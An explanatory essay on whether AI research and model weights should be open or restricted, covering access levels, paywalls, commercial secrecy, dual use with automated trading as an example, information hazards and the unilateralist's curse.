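# Open or restricted access to powerful AI research: public knowledge, misuse risk and the example of automated trading

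## Kinds of access, kinds of barrier, and what automated trading is

A company can share its artificial intelligence (AI) research by announcing a result, publishing a paper, posting its code, selling access to a finished model, or giving the model away. Scientists have long argued about how much research should be public, and AI has intensified the argument because some AI research is itself a working tool.

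Supporters of open access want anyone to be able to read research, and usually to reuse it, without paying or asking permission. Supporters of restricted access would withhold some research and some models from the public for security or commercial reasons. Graded access is a middle position that gives people different levels of access depending on who they are and what they need. It includes staged release (widening the audience step by step) and structured access (use under the developer's controls).

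### What a person can have access to

"Access to AI research" can mean access to at least six things, and they give their holder quite different powers.

| What the holder has | Read | Reproduce | Run | Alter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finding | Only that something works | No | No | No |
| A paper | The method, as far as the authors describe it | Sometimes, with skill, data and hardware | No | No |
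| Code and data | The recipe in full | Yes, with hardware | After training the model | Yes |
| Model weights | Numbers that are hard to interpret | No | Yes, with hardware | Yes |
| Use over the internet | The model's answers | No | Yes, on the developer's terms | Only where the developer allows it |
| Computing power | Nothing by itself | Needed | Needed | Needed |

A published result can be useful even without the method behind it. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced a drug-design system with better predictions than AlphaFold 3, an earlier model of how biological molecules fit together (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). The technical report gave benchmark scores but little detail about how the system was built. A rival laboratory cannot rebuild the system from the report, but it learns that such accuracy is attainable, which helps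 it decide where to spend its research budget.

Papers vary a good deal in how much they disclose. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) sets out seven levels of access to AI models and puts publishing a paper just one step above complete secrecy. But it notes that some papers describe the training process closely enough to make imitation much easier, for instance by including the code that cleans and labels the training data. Even released code may be unusable to outsiders. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that code often depends on libraries (ready-made pieces of software), and that outsiders mostly cannot run it if only the developer has those libraries.

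Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and anyone who downloads the weights avoids that expense. They can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on chosen examples, for instance to improve its command of a minority language or to remove the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests. Although many people call open-weight models "open source", most developers withhold the training data and training code, so outsiders can run and alter the models but cannot repeat the training.

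Releasing weights is also irreversible, whereas a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the subject. Websites that host the files can take them down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a real obstacle for casual misusers. Removal does little to stop a determined person, because copies survive elsewhere.

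When people use a model over the internet, its weights stay on the developer's servers, which keeps the developer in control. Users type into a chat page or connect a program through an application programming interface (API). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists measures a host can take, including monitoring use, limiting the number of requests, investigating abuse, updating safeguards and withdrawing access. None of these works on a downloaded copy. Some developers also sell fine-tuning through the same channel, so a customer can alter a model without having a copy of it.

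Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, may get more access than ordinary customers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access. With black-box access, the tester sees little beyond questions and answers. Grey-box and white-box access progressively reveal more of the model's inner workings and more information about it.

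Hardware can also limit access. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, is free to download, but Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that running even a compressed version on one's own machines took at least eight specialised chips. These cost about $25,000 each, or $200,000 in total, not counting servers. The uncompressed version needed about $300,000 of chips. Renting the same model over the internet cost $5 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent in and $16 per million returned. Much smaller models, including some trained to imitate larger ones, ran on a personal computer. An open-weight release may therefore let companies run a model themselves while most private citizens still depend on somebody else's servers.

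Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, think it has been helpful to describe access as a spectrum from closed to open, but warn that this can mislead because what people can do with a model does not increase in proportion to how much of it they receive. They propose three separate questions instead: which part of the model is accessible, what someone may do with it, and which group that person belongs to. The table supports their view. A person with the weights can alter a model but cannot reproduce it, while a well-equipped laboratory with a detailed paper may be able to reproduce a model it cannot currently run.

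### Price, secrecy and security

People who cannot get at a piece of research meet one of three barriers, which differ in purpose.

The first barrier is price. A paywall requires readers to pay before they can read a paper. A current example from AI is *IEEE Transactions on Affective Computing*, a journal about machines that recognise and respond to human emotion. Its publisher, the engineering society IEEE (2026), runs it as a "hybrid" journal, in which an author can pay $2,645 to make an article free for everyone and other articles stay behind the paywall. In 2026, a company pays IEEE $47,000 for all of that year's IEEE journals at a single site.

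This barrier is getting lower. ACM, a large society of computer scientists, made all its publications free to read on 1 January 2026 and moved the cost to authors and their institutions. STM, the publishers' trade association, reports in *Gold OA continues to drive open access growth as the market matures* that 44% of the articles, reviews and conference papers published in 2025, across all subjects, were immediately free from the publisher. AI researchers also commonly post preprints, free online versions of their papers, usually before peer review, so for much AI research a paywall blocks only the final version.

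Commercial secrecy protects a lead over competitors. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had introduced tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI (recalled in Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent, new data shows*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones in early 2026, so a six-month delay can cover a large part of a company's advantage. The new rules also made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in products, which is a loss to the public as well as to rivals. DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing.

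A security restriction is meant to keep a capability from people who would use it to do harm. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and gave it only to a consortium of technology companies, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). Access has since widened, and the latest version, described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is available to security teams and life scientists who pass a verification programme. Everyone else gets Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or weaken it in risky areas. Governments can also impose this kind of restriction. Export controls interrupted access to an earlier version, Mythos 5, until the US government approved its return to a set of American organisations.

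In practice the purposes overlap. A company that withholds a model for security also withholds it from competitors, and outsiders often have only the company's word for which reason mattered more.

### Dual use

Anthropic explains the restriction on Mythos 5.2 by saying that the model "could be used both for good and for harm". Knowledge or a tool with this property is usually called dual use. For example, a software maker can use a method for finding flaws to find and repair one in its own program. A bad actor, meaning a person or group that would use research or a tool to commit a crime or do serious harm, can use the same method to find the same flaw and break in. Both may read the same paper and do identical work until one repairs the flaw and the other attacks.

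A great deal of ordinary knowledge, including chemistry and locksmithing, is dual-use in this sense, so the label alone is not enough to decide what to withhold. That decision also requires considering marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what was already possible.

### Automated trading

Financial markets are a good place to study these questions because trades leave records and gains and losses can be measured in money. In automated trading, also called algorithmic trading, a computer program buys and sells without a human deciding on each order. Both retail investors (individuals who trade their own money) and proprietary traders (firms that trade their own capital) use it.

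An order is an instruction to buy or sell a certain quantity of something, such as a company's shares. A market order is filled at the best price available now, while a limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept. An exchange is a marketplace that collects orders and matches buyers with sellers. Unmatched limit orders stay in a list called the order book, which other traders can see.

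Suppose the order book for a company's shares shows a buyer waiting at $19.98 and two sellers, one offering 100 shares at $20.02 and the other 300 shares at $20.05. A market order to buy 200 shares takes 100 from the first seller and 100 from the second, at an average of $20.035. The order has moved the market by raising the lowest price on offer from $20.02 to $20.05.

A trading program sends such orders according to a rule. Zerodha's *Explaining the latest SEBI algo trading regulations* (2025), a guide from an Indian stockbroker, gives several examples of rules. A program can follow a trend, or buy on one exchange and sell at a higher price on another. It can also use mean reversion, which means buying shares that have dropped unusually fast to profit if they recover.

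A mean-reversion program might average a share's last five closing prices, buy 100 shares if the price falls 5% below that average, and sell them when the price returns to the same average. If the closing prices are $20.10, $19.90, $20.00, $20.20 and $19.80, their average is $20.00, so the program buys at $19.00 and spends $1,900. If the price returns to $20.00, it sells for $2,000 and makes $100 before fees. If the price falls to $17.00 instead, the shares are worth $200 less than the program paid, and the rule doesn't limit further losses.

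A person wrote that rule. In reinforcement learning, a program finds its own way of trading by trial and error, earning a reward for good results and a penalty for bad ones. The designer decides what the program can see (recent prices, say, and the shares it already holds), what it can do (buy, sell or wait) and how to score it. A simple score for each step is:

reward = shares held × change in price − trading costs

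With 100 shares, a rise from $20.00 to $20.10 and $2 in fees, the reward is $8. If the price had fallen to $19.90, the reward would have been −$12. The program makes many such steps on past or simulated prices, and after each batch the training procedure adjusts the program's weights so that actions with higher rewards become more likely. The resulting strategy may have no short description in words, and it may fail in a real market that behaves differently from the training data.

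Other programs trade on news using a large language model, an AI model trained on huge amounts of text. The program gives the model a headline, such as one reporting that a carmaker has cut its profit forecast, and uses it to classify the news as good or bad for the shares. If the model classifies the news as bad, an ordinary rule sends an order to sell. In some designs, the model chooses the order itself.

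These programs differ in what an outsider would need to copy them. The mean-reversion rule fits in two sentences, so anyone who reads it can copy it. A firm that uses reinforcement learning can publish its training method and keep the valuable part, the weights and data, private. A trader who uses a language model over the internet depends on a company that can change the model or cut off access.

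Trading knowledge is also dual-use. Market manipulation is conduct that gives other traders a false picture of supply, demand or price so that the manipulator can profit. Spoofing is a form of manipulation in which a trader misleads others about supply or demand by placing orders with the intent to cancel them. An exact account of how spoofing looks in an order book helps exchange staff detect it, but could also help someone who wants to try it. The reward formula above does not distinguish honest profit from dishonest profit, so a designer who cares about that distinction has to add it.

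A paywall keeps out students and retail investors who cannot afford the paper, whatever their purpose, but not a bad actor who can. Commercial secrecy excludes nearly everyone outside the company. Vetting is an attempt to sort people by what they are likely to do, though an honest applicant without a recognised employer may have trouble passing. Assessing a barrier to any piece of research therefore means asking whom it keeps out and who would gain access without it.

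## The case for open access

Defenders of open access want research to be public unless somebody shows a good reason to withhold it. Their arguments concern who paid for the work, who can check it, what citizens need to know, and who ends up with power over the technology. A person can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest, and some cover much more company research than others.

### Public money

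Governments fund a large part of scientific research. When the resulting papers are behind a paywall, taxpayers have to pay again to read about work they already funded. This complaint applies to much AI research. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied about 6,500 papers on foundation models, the large models that people adapt to many different tasks. Only 15% of the papers named a type of funder. About 85% of those had government money, but the share across all the papers could be quite different.

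Some funders have acted on the argument. Davis, Lewenstein and colleagues (2008) noted in *Open access publishing, article downloads, and citations* that the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, had policies on authors posting free copies of their papers. The White House later required papers and data from all federally funded research to be free online by the end of 2025. The AI researcher Andrew Ng welcomed that rule in *Scientific Research Wants to be Free*. Ng objects that academics review papers for for-profit journals without pay while the publishers keep the profit.

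This argument applies much better to university papers than to the leading models. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 and universities produced one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which takes its list of models from the research group Epoch AI. A company that spent its own money can reasonably say that taxpayers have no claim on the result. The argument has limits even for publicly funded work, since governments also pay for military research and keep it secret. At most, the argument puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to charge for research or withhold it.

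### Errors and dangers

Authors miss mistakes in their own work, and outsiders can find those mistakes only if they see enough of the work. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to check what 56,800 papers at five leading AI conferences disclosed between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%.

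They then estimated how many of these papers other researchers could reproduce, meaning that they could follow the documentation and reach the same conclusions. An earlier team had tried this by hand. It succeeded with 86% of papers that shared code and data, but with only 33% of those that shared data alone. In 2024, 64% of papers had both and another 27% had only open data, so the estimate is:

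0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.64

That is 64%, up from 28% in 2014. The estimate is rough, because the success rates come from tiny samples (6 of 7 papers and 5 of 15) and researchers who share code may also be more careful. But the direction is what one would expect, since a reader without the code has to guess at whatever the paper leaves out.

Developers of the leading models disclose much less. According to Stanford HAI, they released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code, and only 4 with open-source training code. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on what they make public about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025.

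Developers have also published safety documents late. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's testing and limits. OpenAI had published the equivalent document for Deep Research weeks after launch. In August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the late model card (Nolan, 2025).

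Secrecy can hide dangers as well as errors. People with access to a model's weights can search for concealed faults, such as a tendency to write security holes into code, before a hospital or bank relies on the model. Sharing the weights privately with a few trusted evaluators would meet much of this need, as supporters of restriction could point out. But the company would choose the evaluators, and outsiders would have no way to tell whether they were rigorous.

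### Citizens and power

Citizens vote on how governments should regulate AI, and they cannot judge a technology they are not allowed to read about. Few of them will ever read a research paper, so they depend on journalists, trade unions, doctors and regulators who do, and who also need access.

In November 2026 some of Google DeepMind's own staff made this argument against their employer. Many had signed contracts with a non-disparagement clause forbidding criticism of the company. One told the Washington Post that the public "wants to know and deserves to know" about harms (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). Google replied that it did not apply the clause to former employees and had already changed the contracts of new ones (Radar Digital, 2026, *Google DeepMind*). Researchers still wanted the older contracts changed. *The Google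 Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) calls Google's position on former staff a U-turn and partly credits Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer. Free access to papers would not have solved this problem, because employees may know about harms that nobody has written up.

The argument about power concerns who can use and change the technology. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, warns of "digital feudalism", in which a few companies keep the best models to themselves and everyone else has to rent models they depend on but cannot properly inspect or adapt. Production is concentrated. By Stanford HAI's count, OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, and most of the year's notable models came from the United States (50) or China (30). A government that decides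 who may use a model, as the US government did with Mythos 5, gains similar power over everyone who needs it.

Open weights reduce a company's control over its AI model by letting others alter the model and run it themselves. By August 2025, developers had shared about 140,000 altered versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to AI Frontiers. A business that runs such a model on its own machines also keeps its data from the company that built it.

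The commentary concedes that open models are easier to misuse, and it accepts restrictions on tools that have no plausible lawful use. The cost of training is a harder problem for its case, because open weights spread the ability to use models more than the ability to make them. Training a leading model costs so much that outsiders depend on a rich company's continued willingness to give the weights away. Meta, for years the best-known company doing so, had by then delayed its largest open model and suggested that it might keep future ones behind a paywall.

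### How machine learning came to publish freely

Researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, rejected paywalls early. In 2001 the field's main journal, *Machine Learning*, charged institutions $1,050 a year for unrestricted access and individuals $120. None of the revenue went to authors. That October, 40 members of the editorial board resigned together. Jordan (2001) circulated their letter in an email titled *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*. They objected that the fees cut the field off from a much larger community of possible researchers around the world. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI.

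Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist at MIT, founded the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in spring 2000. Anyone could read it online for free, authors kept their copyright, and the editorial board controlled the content.

Five days later, Holte (2001), in *Machine Learning journal*, replied on behalf of *Machine Learning* and disputed that it was closed. The reply said that everyone could already access the journal's articles electronically, and that a new agreement let authors give individual copies to students and colleagues. These arrangements would have been less helpful to a reader who had no subscription and knew no author. According to Ng, many researchers promptly moved to the free journal, and *Machine Learning* declined quickly.

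The dispute resumed in 2018, when Springer Nature announced *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a subscription journal due to launch in January 2019. Thomas Dietterich, one of the 40 who had resigned in 2001, coordinated a petition whose signatories promised not to submit papers to the journal, review for it or edit it (Retraction Watch, 2018). More than 2,500 people had signed by 9 May, according to *Machine learning scientists protest as Nature moves into field* (Times Higher Education, 2018). *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal—and Shunning Others?* (Price, 2018) quotes a report in Science that put the number at about 3,000 by 15 May.

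The signatories also rejected journals that are free to read but charge authors, because they wanted journals to be free for both. Such a fee moves the barrier from readers to authors, and a researcher at a poor university may be unable to pay it. In a reply that The Next Web reproduced, *Nature Machine Intelligence* said it could exist alongside free journals and would help to connect different fields.

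### What free access does for readers

Making papers free should bring them more readers, and many people expected it to bring more citations too. Earlier studies often found that free articles received 200% to 700% more citations than others. But authors may choose their best work to post, and well-known authors may post more of their work, in which case those articles would have been cited more anyway. To avoid this problem, Davis and colleagues chose articles at random. Between January and April 2007, they made 247 new articles in 11 physiology journals free to read and kept 1,372 others subscriber-only for the first year, as the journals usually did.

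| Measure | Free articles compared with subscription articles | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full-text downloads, first six months | 89% more | 76% to 103% more |
| PDF downloads, first six months | 42% more | 32% to 52% more |
| Unique visitors, first six months | 23% more | 16% to 30% more |
| Abstract downloads, first six months | 24% fewer | 19% to 29% fewer |
| Citations after 9 to 12 months | 5% fewer | 19% fewer to 10% more |

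The free articles had more readers but no more citations. The last interval is consistent with a small gain, but one much smaller than the earlier figures. A follow-up of at most a year is short, but Davis (2011), in *Open access, readership, citations*, reported a larger trial that ran for three years. It covered 36 journals in the sciences, social sciences and humanities, with 712 free articles and 2,533 available only to subscribers. Again, the free articles had more downloads and a broader audience, but were cited no more often and no sooner.

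Davis's explanation is that the people who write scientific articles mostly work at universities that already subscribe to the journals. The extra readers are outside that group and include practitioners, who use research but rarely publish it. If so, the trials support the argument about citizens but do little to support the claim that free papers speed up science.

Neither trial studied AI, and a download does not prove that anyone read the article. The trials also made only one article in five or six free, in journals that otherwise stayed closed. In machine learning, almost the whole field became open, including to researchers at institutions with no subscriptions. Ng is sure that this contributed to the rapid rise of AI, but trials that opened so few articles cannot show whether that is right.

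### Which barriers matter now

Preprints have made price a small barrier to reading papers from the leading AI conferences. *Deep learning, deep change?* (2018) found that in 2017, over 55% of the papers at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, one of the most prestigious, were already on arXiv, the main preprint site.

Paywalls matter more to people who read applied work in journals. Stanford HAI counted about 124,000 AI publications in journals and 62,500 in preprint repositories for 2024. Many of the journal articles are free somewhere, but a nurse or an engineer who looks for AI research in a specialist journal may still have to pay to read it.

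Research that is never published is a bigger obstacle. Seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times about the company's tougher review and six-month embargo, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind blocked some papers entirely, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Researchers also said it had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

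A six-month delay in publication slows other researchers down. Withholding unflattering results while publishing flattering ones gives readers too high an opinion of the models. The evidence is testimony from a handful of insiders, so it cannot show how often this happened.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard runs Iris.ai, a Norwegian company that builds AI for scientists. She doubted that DeepMind would release something like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. More than 2 million researchers have used AlphaFold 2. Her company benefits from other people's open research, but so do most university laboratories.

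It is harder to say whether companies in general publish less. The share of AI papers with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020 and then slipped a little, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025). The number of these papers may still have risen, because the field grew so fast. The shift towards control is clearer for models. Developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an API, the most common form of release. In September 2026 Google cited safety when it withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

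Academic researchers also lack computing power. In a 2024 survey, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processing units (GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computing) at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more over the internet. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, Allen and Taufer (2026) compare those figures with the computing power used to train notable models, which has been doubling about every five months. A university with four chips per researcher falls further behind each year, even if every company publishes everything.

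Resources are also unequal between universities. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on shared national systems, even though those systems exist partly to help researchers elsewhere.

### A paywall as a security filter

A paywall is a poor filter against misuse because it selects readers by their ability to pay, regardless of what they intend to do. In 2018 a single article in *Nature* cost $22, according to Gizmodo. At that price, a student who needs 40 articles has to pay $880. A trader who hopes to make $50,000 by spoofing can buy the one article that explains how exchanges detect spoofing with less than 0.05% of the expected profit.

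Paywalls also fail to contain research, because authors send copies to colleagues and post their own versions. Davis et al. observe that subscription barriers "are, in reality, porous". Publishers themselves sell paywalled research in bulk to AI companies. *AI and the struggle for control over research*, by Waibel and Hansen, reports that Taylor & Francis expected $75 million in a single year from licensing academic publications this way, and Wiley $44 million. These deals let AI companies train their models on research that members of the public cannot read without a subscription.

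A paywall puts off far more people who mean no harm than people who do. The effort of getting past it and the record left by a purchase might deter a bored teenager, but they would not deter anyone with a plan.

Paid access to a model over the internet is often called a paywall too, but it differs because the host keeps control of the model. Even AI Frontiers, which argues against relying on paywalls as a main defence against catastrophe, accepts that such control measurably reduces some risks. The protection comes from the host's monitoring, so it would be just as good if the service were free.

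### Readers without skill or computers

A sceptic could accept all this and still doubt that free access to papers helps many people. Most citizens cannot understand a machine-learning paper, and most of those who can do not own the hardware to apply it. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a "compute divide" that has undone much of what preprints and free software once did for poorer universities, especially in the Global South.

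The sceptic is right about training the largest models, but most research is on a smaller scale. Hao and colleagues found that accepted papers on foundation models used a median of four GPUs, and that only 13% of the papers dealt with the expensive first stage of training. Nearly half studied how to run existing models. Researchers used Meta's open-weight Llama models most, so a good part of university research depends on somebody having released the weights.

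The median of four GPUs may partly reflect what academics can get, since the typical academic in the 2024 survey could also use four. Hao and colleagues also found that institutions with more computing power tended to produce more frequently cited papers. But more power does not guarantee more influence, as the title of *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of papers on language processing, indicates. Masakhane, a volunteer network, builds tools for African languages through open collaboration. A large company might see little profit in this work.

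Reading research can help even people who will never train a model. A retail investor with a laptop and a list of past prices can test the five-day mean-reversion rule described earlier and learn that fees would have wiped out the gains before paying for a program built on it. Whether a published rule stays profitable is a separate question. Doctors can check whether the patients in a study resemble the ones they treat.

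Governments can also help with the lack of computers. A pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers and teachers access to computing power, supported about 900 teams in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million to set up an operations centre for a permanent version, according to Allen and Taufer. That sum is small compared with what companies spend, and it is not yet clear whether the permanent version will reach poorer institutions.

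The sceptic's point is also an argument against secrecy. If a paper is useless without skill and hardware, an unskilled bad actor cannot use it either. Those who could exploit it, such as a hostile government, have trained people and money, so charging for access will not keep them out.

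## The case for restricting access

Supporters of restricted access can agree that a paywall is a poor filter. They want to hold back some research because it is dangerous, regardless of who can afford to read it, and many are content for the rest to stay public. Much of their case rests on the fear that habits of openness that do good today will do harm once AI is far more powerful.

### Openness now and later

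*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a paper the philosopher Nick Bostrom first circulated in 2016, argues that openness has different effects in the short and long term. Bostrom used "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code and publishing methods and insights as soon as practical.

He thinks openness is beneficial in the short term. Copying code costs almost nothing, so releasing it lets more people use existing techniques, and a laboratory that chooses to be more open probably speeds up research a little. He is less sure about requiring everyone to be open, because companies might invest less if they could not profit from their discoveries.

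The long-term worry is AI that equals or surpasses people at most things. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them will be close to the front. If making such a system safe adds six months to development, a developer with a two-year lead can do the work and still be first, but one with a three-month lead will lose to a rival who skips it. A safety measure that makes the system slower creates the same problem. More rivals also make it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

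Bostrom gives more weight to this effect on the race than to the effect on the overall speed of progress, which he expects to be modest. He also grants that openness makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits of advanced AI to itself. He points out that systems built from the same open code may share the same flaw, which is a problem for those who hope that many AI systems in many hands would hold each other in check.

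He still favours openness about safety techniques, because outsiders may be especially useful in safety work. Developers constantly test what their systems can do, so they can fool themselves about safety more easily than about ability. He also generally favours openness about a developer's goals and governance.

Part of the disagreement is about values. Nearly 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who prioritizes people alive today has a strong reason to want powerful AI, and the medicine it might bring, sooner. Someone who counts future generations equally has more reason to accept delays for safety.

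A developer could also publish freely at first and stop later, since research published long before the dangerous period would have spread by then anyway. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed this to Elon Musk in a 2016 email. He feared a "hard takeoff", a very sudden rise in AI's abilities, in which published work might help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe system. As AI came closer, he wrote, "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup", according to OpenAI (2024), which published the exchange after Musk sued. Bostrom had noticed, however, that a developer who can stop sharing at any time has not made a credible promise to share the benefits.

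### How true information does harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) introduced much of the vocabulary used to argue for restricting access. It defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it.

The most obvious kind of dangerous information is what Nick Bostrom calls a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard is a general idea that can be dangerous even without such detail. Once people know that a nuclear bomb is possible, a capable team can work out much of the rest. Similarly, a rival drug company learns something from Isomorphic Labs' benchmark scores alone.

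A paper can create an attention hazard even when everything in it is already public, because a bad actor has to find an effective way to do harm among many possible ones. A paper that ranked stock exchanges by how badly they detect spoofing might contain only published facts and still save a manipulator weeks of work. "It is already on the internet" is therefore an incomplete defence of publication, though researchers can try to measure how much a given paper adds.

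Secrecy can also draw attention. *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom describes as a rather dull book, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the benefits of knowledge are so large. He suggests that the best reason for an absolute commitment to free inquiry may itself be an information hazard, the risk that exceptions would erode a valuable and fragile norm.

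### Releases that nobody can take back

A company can change a bad price the next week, but it cannot recall a paper that people have read or, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary*, model weights that they have downloaded.

This gives developers a reason to wait when they are unsure. In an invented example, a model has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case releasing its weights does 10 units of good a year, and a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case release does 60 units of harm a year. A year of either testing or public use would show whether the model is safe. Over ten years, the choices compare as follows.

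| Choice | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to withdraw | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30 |
| Test for a year, then release only if safe | 0.9 × 90 = 81 |
| Release now and withdraw after a year if dangerous | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 60 = 84 |

Testing the model for a year before release is much better than releasing it at once, because the developer can't withdraw it afterward. If it could, immediate release would be slightly better. The case for testing first depends on the year being informative. If the tests settled nothing, the developer would have given up a year of benefits for no reason. A company that profits from delay can also keep asking for another year.

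Governments still have some means of control after a release. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work if they apply at the right points.

### One careless publisher

Several groups often have similar results, and any one of them can make them public. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this biases the outcome towards publication even if every group is honest and wants only the common good, because the group that most underestimates the danger can publish whatever the others decide.

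Suppose ten groups each hold a result that is in fact too dangerous to publish, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten get it right is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If each group independently has a 5% chance of making an error, the chance that at least one of 50 groups does so is 92%. To bring the risk for ten groups down to 5%, each would have to cut its error rate to about 0.5%.

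Having more groups adds less risk if they tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they all rely on the same faulty safety test. If they always judge alike, ten groups are no more dangerous than one. In the middle row of the table, all ten share a single judgement half the time and judge independently otherwise. The table also shows what happens if they agree to publish only when at least six of the ten are in favour.

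| Errors | Chance of publication if any group may publish | Chance if six must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | About 3 in a million |
| Shared half the time | 23% | 2.5% |
| Always shared | 5% | 5% |

Correlation makes a lone careless publisher less likely, but it also makes a vote much less useful. AI developers read the same papers and use many of the same tests, so 40% is probably too high for them, and a committee of developers would offer less protection than the first row suggests.

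As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each group becomes less willing to act alone. The groups can share their evidence, follow existing rules or hold a vote. A group that cannot consult the others can still demand stronger evidence before it publishes, since it should ask why nobody else has published. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online reply, argues that rational groups would make this adjustment anyway, which weakens the curse, but agrees that a majority vote does far better.

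There are precedents for both restraint and disclosure. In mid-1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced safety guidelines. In the late 1970s, staff at the *Progressive* magazine worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it. Only four governments were thought to know the mechanism, and all had kept it secret. The staff believed that nuclear secrecy let a small elite make policy without public scrutiny.

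A critic can point out that acting alone has often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues accept that their principle might have done more harm than good in the past. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another online reply, concludes that people who want something withheld should argue from the specific harm it would do. That seems right, because the arithmetic starts from the assumption that the result is dangerous, so nobody can use it to decide whether the result is dangerous.

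Restraint in one country also has limited effect. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, China has embraced open-weight models. If a Chinese company is about to release a comparable model, an American company can only delay public access to such a model by withholding its own.

### Weighing deaths against benefits

Few people on either side put numbers on what they expect. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, did so in a post on 9 June 2025, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (Greenblatt, 2025). Anthropic had recently said it could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Greenblatt asked what would happen if models with that ability had open weights.

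His estimate is about 100,000 extra deaths a year. This is an average over many possible futures, most of which contain no disaster, and he compares it with a world in which only closed models with good safeguards have the ability. It rests on two main assumptions:

- A pandemic like COVID-19 kills about 30 million people.
- Open weights at this level would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%".

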